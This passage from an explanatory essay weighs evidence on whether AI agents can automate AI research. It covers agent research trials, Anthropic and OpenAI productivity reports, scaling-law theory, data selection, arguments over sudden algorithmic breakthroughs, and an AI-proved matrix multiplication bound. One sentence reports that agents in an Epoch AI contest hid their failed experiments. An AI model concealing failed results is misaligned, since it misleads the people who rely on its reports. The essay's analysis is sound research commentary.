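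The agents also made poor use of warnings from another AI, which they could ask to review their drafts. In some fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research, and they finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

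By contrast, the agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix, and the group's median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. The agents did better than expected on engineering and worse on research.

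Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were far from the threshold, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in almost all the same ways. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not hide failed experiments. This may be because a negative result was acceptable for a paper but not for a contest with a score to beat.

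Agents do better when the goal is a number they can measure. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete, without internet access, to cut the number of training steps a small language model needs. This was a version of the speed contest in which Jordan's team developed Muon. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but every successful run combined techniques similar to published ones.

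### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, gives a much more favourable picture. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

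Anthropic also gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the speedups would be much smaller for real training, but the comparison with a person is fair because both had the same task.

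In another project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models, so the small experiments were a poor guide to how it would work at that scale.

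In both this project and the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to come up with their own hypotheses. The main difference was that Anthropic's agents could use a score to see whether an idea had worked. In the trial, the agents had to judge for themselves whether a question was settled and whether a failed approach was worth trying again.

Anthropic's most direct evidence on judgement comes from 129 working sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time with Mythos Preview, up from 51% with a model from five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only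 about 20% of the time.

Companies that sell AI have a reason to report its successes. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes the reports hard to generalize from.

OpenAI reports a similar division of labour. In the six months to July 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents produced very little text about high-level planning. Automation is also uneven within engineering. By October, according to OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

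Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarizes the same report's account of where the ideas for new models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea was human but had only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

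### How much the missing judgement matters

Anthropic acknowledges that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. It argues that this may not slow progress much, because breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that work.

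Past gains only partly support this argument. Gundlach's team estimated that the Transformer accounted for nearly three quarters of the improvement in efficiency up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. An AI that could only make incremental improvements would have missed most of that improvement. But Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better training recipes after 2019. Much of data selection consists of testing which text improves a model. If most future gains come from this kind of testing, agents could produce many of them without a new idea as important as the Transformer.

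People can also become the bottleneck. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes the other 95% instantaneous, research goes at most 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. The 20-fold limit would disappear if AI also chose the directions, so the evidence on its judgement matters more for self-improvement than the much larger numbers for code.

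The trials are therefore better evidence of when the loop could begin than of what it would do afterwards. To estimate r, researchers would have to vary the amount of research effort and measure how much efficiency improves. A company could give similar projects the same compute but different numbers of agents, then compare the results. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a reason to doubt that such experiments can settle the question while AI cannot do all of the research. Adding agents would soon stop helping, because they would run out of work they can do without people. The estimate of r would then be low, even if the loop would speed up once AI could do all of the research.

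## Whether a full theory is coming, and what a single advance could change

As long as machine learning stays mainly empirical, progress depends on how many experiments people and AI systems can run. A theory that predicted the results would make many of those experiments unnecessary. Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in April 2026 that such a theory is starting to emerge. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how things move. It would predict averages over a whole network, such as its loss, but not what any single parameter does. Several of them did work described above, including Cohen on the edge of stability and Michaud on quanta, so they are partly assessing their own field.

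### Five lines of evidence

Their first argument is that theorists can already solve some simple networks exactly. A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions. It still trains in a complicated way, because its layers multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from a suitable starting point, such a network learns each pattern in its data separately. Let s be the strength of a pattern in the data and a the strength the network has learned so far. With two layers,

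rate of change of a ∝ a(s − a)

While a, the amount of a pattern the network has learned, is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, the pattern's strength, so a pattern three times as strong appears in roughly a third of the time. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, just as the ideal gas law comes from assuming infinitely many molecules but works for real gases. Many theorists suspect that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one. Simon and colleagues say this idea would be refuted if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

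Some measurements of trained networks also follow simple rules. Examples include scaling laws, the edge of stability, and neural collapse. In neural collapse, which happens late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same values for all images of one class, and the class averages end up equally far apart.

Theorists have also worked out how to set some hyperparameters, as in maximal update parameterization (muP). In plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps gives almost the same training path. For algorithms like Adam, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

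The last argument is that different networks often arrive at similar solutions. Two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models, although recent work found that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

None of this explains the scaling laws. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. They list predicting the exponents in advance among ten problems they expect the field to solve within a decade. Theorists also disagree about whether the exponents are simple fractions. Simon and colleagues remark that they do not look like simple fractions, whereas under Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis they are exactly 1/3 and 1/6.

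The case for expecting a full theory rests partly on history. Steam engines prompted physicists to develop a theory of heat, and Newton derived the laws that Kepler had found by fitting data. But these examples leave out empirical rules that have not led to a theory. Nobody has found a deeper law behind the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun, which correctly gave the distance of Uranus but failed for Neptune. Scaling laws have held over a far wider range than that rule, so they are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they may still have no simple explanation.

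### Objections and replies

Skeptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the networks worth explaining are recent, that researchers can measure everything inside them, and that physicists and neuroscientists have now joined the search. Major sciences also took decades to develop. *Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some theory will probably emerge but finds the case for its usefulness much weaker. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained facts practitioners already knew.

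Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model. The reply is that a theory of one small part can still be useful, as muP is. The reviewer counters that people could have found muP by experiment or from a very simple model, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theory has not helped them with language models. But according to a summary of the paper by Simon and colleagues on the website of Imbue, where Simon works, developers use muP in production-scale training. A derivation from a very simple model would also still be theory, as the simple argument about sums of n terms is, though the reviewer's point does suggest that elaborate mathematics may have added little.

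People who care about what models do may doubt that learning mechanics, a theory of averages, will tell them anything. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behavior to psychology. They expect each level to support the next. The reviewer notes that learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. It also would not show which abilities appear at which loss.

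Some researchers think the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. In the comments on the review, one reader argued that the important complexity must be in the data, because so much sophisticated work on networks has failed to connect with the best language models. For example, the reader said, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody can derive this from the three tasks' loss functions. The reviewer answered that the learner matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any data, and that a theory of data might prove just as useless in practice. The experiments on random graphs described earlier favour the view that both matter.

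### Explanations, coefficients and exponents

A correct theory might change nothing in practice. Liu and Gore's formula implies that a network's width and depth should grow in proportion, which many developers were already doing. Even if the rest of their theory is right, it might not change the cost of a better model.

A theory could also lead to a better coefficient or a better exponent. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −1/6, as their formula implies, halving it takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. With an exponent of −1/3, it would take 2^3, or 8, times. The table compares a method with this better exponent to one that keeps the old exponent but always saves 90% of the compute. The figures are multiples of today's compute and assume that the method with the better exponent starts from today's loss.

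| Reducible loss falls to | Exponent 1/6 | Exponent 1/6 with a tenfold saving | Exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 64 | 6.4 | 8 |
| One quarter | 4,096 | 410 | 64 |
| One tenth | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The tenfold saving is slightly better for the first halving and far worse after that. Developers who test only small models could easily reject a method with a better exponent, because it may start from a higher loss. Suppose a method with an exponent of 1/3 has twice the reducible loss of one with an exponent of 1/6 in the first tests. It then needs 64 times the compute of those tests to match the other method. If its reducible loss is three times as high, it needs 729 times.

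Doubling the exponent from 1/6 to 1/3 would be hard if Liu and Gore are right. In their formula, halving the reducible loss takes twice the width, twice the depth and eight times the training tokens. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, so compute rises by a factor of 4 × 2 × 8 = 64. The factor of 8 comes from the softmax function, which slows training. If someone removed that slowdown completely, so that doubling the tokens halved the part of the loss due to limited data, the total would still be 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, for an exponent of 1/4. Reaching 1/3 would also require a better way to use width or depth. Developers could use an explanation like this to decide which part of the network to change.

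A few experiments hint that scaling exponents can change. The Transformer's exponent was somewhat higher than the LSTM's, muP seemed to raise the parameter exponent in very small models, and convolutional networks exceeded the predicted data exponent on artificial languages. Nobody has shown a change as large as a doubling in a large language model.

### Choosing data instead of adding it

A developer might also escape the power law by choosing training examples well. Suppose a model has to find the boundary between two classes on a line from 0 to 1. A thousand labelled points at random positions typically narrow it to a gap of about 0.002, and doubling the number of points halves the gap. But if the developer picks each new point from the middle of the remaining gap, ten points narrow it to about 0.001. Each additional point halves the gap again, so the error falls exponentially.

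Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) studied this idea in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. In a simple model that they could solve, the error fell exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided that they chose those examples with a good enough score. With an imperfect score, the power law eventually returned. They found that keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful, and keeping the easiest works best when it is scarce. In tests on three image collections, the error of real networks also fell faster than a power law over the range they covered. But of the ten scores that the team compared on ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, most worked poorly, and the best needed a lot of compute and a label for every image. The team then devised a score that needs less compute and no labels, and it did about as well as the best of the ten.

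Selection reduces training but not the amount of data to collect. Finding ten points so close to the right positions requires a pool of about a thousand, and the error still falls only as a power law in the size of the pool. Scoring the pool also takes compute. A prediction takes about a third of the operations of a training step, so a developer who scores every example with a model of the same size can save at most a factor of three. A smaller scoring model saves more, but the exponent for total compute improves only if scoring an example takes a shrinking fraction of the compute needed to train on it as the pool grows.

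Goyal, Maini and colleagues later found another limit in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024): the best share of data to keep depends on the compute budget. Strict filtering leaves a small collection whose examples lose value with each repetition, so a developer with more compute should filter less strictly. Better text has still been one of the largest sources of progress, with a twelvefold gain between 2019 and 2025 in Patel and Han's experiments. That figure comes from a single compute budget, so it does not show whether better text raises the exponent or only improves the coefficient.

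### The case for a sudden advance

Forecasts such as Cotra's assume that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that, if so, older algorithms should match newer ones when given correspondingly more compute. In examples quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he argued that on Cotra's assumptions, methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and methods from 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Yudkowsky considered this absurd and concluded that the first general AI would come from an approach that uses compute in a completely different way.

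In a reply quoted in the same essay, Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute within which adding more helps. Old and new algorithms perform about equally well at the low end, but the new one keeps improving after the old one has stopped. According to Paul Christiano's figures from chess, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the actual winner, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. But the old programs could hardly have reached the strength of 2015 on any hardware. Software therefore looks like a minor factor in matching old results but an essential one in getting new ones. The factor of 50 is the relevant figure for a sudden advance, because a team that received twenty years of chess software all at once would have had that much of a lead over its rivals.

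A change of approach can also make the goal look further away. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 and was almost exactly right about the growth of computing power, but he did not account for the much larger amount of compute needed for training. Yudkowsky accepts that new approaches can require more compute but expects them, on balance, to reduce the amount needed.

Steven Byrnes makes a more specific prediction in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. The evidence is the human cortex, which Byrnes describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it let people invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign. Byrnes guesses that once an AI of this kind does anything impressive,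 making it superintelligent will take at most 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions in *AI 2027*. It might need only a single gaming chip to train. That guess rests on views about what the brain computes, which Byrnes does not defend in the post.

Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, so it may seem strange that nobody has found such a powerful method. Wheeled suitcases were an exception, however, and Byrnes also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory that mathematicians had not solved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. Byrnes expected language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI only as tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The theorems that AI has proved since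 then, discussed below, make a larger role more plausible.

### Why a new method might arrive gradually

In the most detailed reply, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects people to build a weak version of any new method before a strong one, and to combine it with language models as soon as that helps. The weak version would also be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match a top expert, so it would first work on a huge cluster of chips, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Even a method with a simple core can take a long time to develop. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, which took many years to develop.

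Go shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on how people measure it. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than any human. But Go programs as a whole took years to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times the compute when each system is properly designed for its compute budget.

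Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful on its own. A third replied that this might not help engineers who copy the parts in a different order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes agrees that early versions will be weak but expects them to do nothing that language models cannot already do. The disagreement is therefore about whether a partial version of the new method would beat existing AI at anything. If it would, companies would notice and invest while the method was still weak; otherwise, the first visible success would come when the work was almost finished.

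A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that anyone who doubts that language models can become general AI has no good reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates the wait for the next breakthrough from the age of the last one, the Transformer, which is nine years old. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between two such breakthroughs, the chance of waiting more than another t years is 9/(9 + t). This gives a 50% chance of a breakthrough within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The rule uses only one interval and does not estimate whether the next breakthrough would be enough for self-improving AI. Still, it shows that needing a new method does not by itself put general AI far in the future.

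### The Transformer and reasoning models as tests

The Transformer fits parts of both arguments. Its measured gain over the LSTM was much more than the factor of two in Yudkowsky's example, but it grew with compute, as Xu's account predicts. Its designers also built on other researchers' earlier use of attention in older kinds of network. According to Astral Codex Ten, ChatGPT, the first commercial success based on the design, came five years after the Transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up.

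A similar discovery might have a faster effect today. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If a new method equaled the Transformer at 10^17 operations and then pulled ahead at the same rate, it would save a factor of 2.4^8, or about 1,100, at 10^25 operations. In 2017 no company could use the Transformer at such a scale, so the benefit arrived as budgets grew. Today's companies already have the chips and could get most of the benefit in a few training runs. The size of the gain is very uncertain because this estimate extrapolates a trend from tiny models by eight powers of ten, but the reason for expecting a faster effect doesn't depend on the exact number.

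Reasoning models are a test case on a shorter timescale. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released o1. The method combined reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, both of which researchers already knew. Epoch AI then measured faster progress, a clear change in the trend that nobody could have predicted from pretraining loss. But o1 improved on an already useful system, and later versions got better step by step.

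Both cases look more like the gradual story, in which a new method speeds up an existing trend. They are weak evidence against Byrnes, because his prediction concerns a different kind of algorithm and two well-known successes are a small sample. But they do count against forecasts that assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

### Whether AI could supply the theory

Simon and colleagues discussed the objection that AI will work out a theory of deep learning before people do. They thought it unlikely that AI would suddenly do this alone, and expected human experts to remain involved. Within months, AI systems were proving major theorems, including one about matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the compute in training.

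Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes about n^3 operations. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer contains n^2 numbers, and a well-known conjecture held that methods could get arbitrarily close to 2. In October 2026 an unnamed OpenAI model found methods that get arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. In November OpenAI published an AI-written proof that no method can do better, along with a version for the proof checker Lean that covers methods without division. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the proof uses a different problem, checking several lists for repeated entries. A faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress the networks that check the lists further than a limit on that problem allows. According to Kasanmascheff,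 in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove that the exponent must be above 2 at all.

The result will not make AI cheaper for now. The November paper contains no faster algorithm, and NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that ChatGPT and similar tools will not suddenly speed up. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit. In practice, constant factors, memory access, parallel processing and hardware design also matter, as IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out.

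Even a practical method at the new limit would help less than a doubled exponent. Doubling a network's width quadruples the work per token with the textbook method, but would multiply it by 2^1.25, or about 2.4, at the 9/4 limit. On Liu and Gore's formula, halving the reducible loss would then take 2.4 × 2 × 8, or about 38, times the compute instead of 64. Developers could gain no more than this from faster exact multiplication, because the theorem rules out any method that beats the limit.

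The matrix problem had a precise statement before the model started. Mathematicians had agreed on what counts as an operation, and a computer can check a proof line by line. The question of why a language model's loss follows a power law has not yet been stated that precisely. Someone first has to decide what to assume about text, the network and its training. The accounts described earlier start from different assumptions and predict data exponents from 0.26 to 0.50 for the same Chinchilla runs. Proving more theorems from each set of assumptions would not show which set describes real text.

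AI could still speed up the parts of the theory that people can state precisely. For example, theorists would like a proof that sharpness rises in realistic networks, and rigorous results that cover attention. If proofs became easy to produce, theorists could also work out the consequences of many assumptions and compare them with experiments.

Finding the right assumptions may be harder for AI, because agents in the trials described earlier were poor judges of which ideas were worth pursuing. They did much better when they had a score to improve, and a theory of scaling can be scored by how accurately it predicts exponents. Researchers could generate artificial languages, ask agents to predict how the loss will fall on each, and only then train the models. The predictions would have to come first because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit any exponents already measured.

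People might still fail to recognize a good theory if an AI produced one. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the matrix paper contains a second major result, which OpenAI did not announce. This result shows that a circuit needs more than a constant number of logic gates per entry to check a list for repeats. Researchers had been stuck on such bounds for general circuits since the early 1970s. Two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed the result while reading the paper, where it was only a step in the argument. Zamir found the text long and hard to follow, and did not know whether anyone at OpenAI had realized what it contained.
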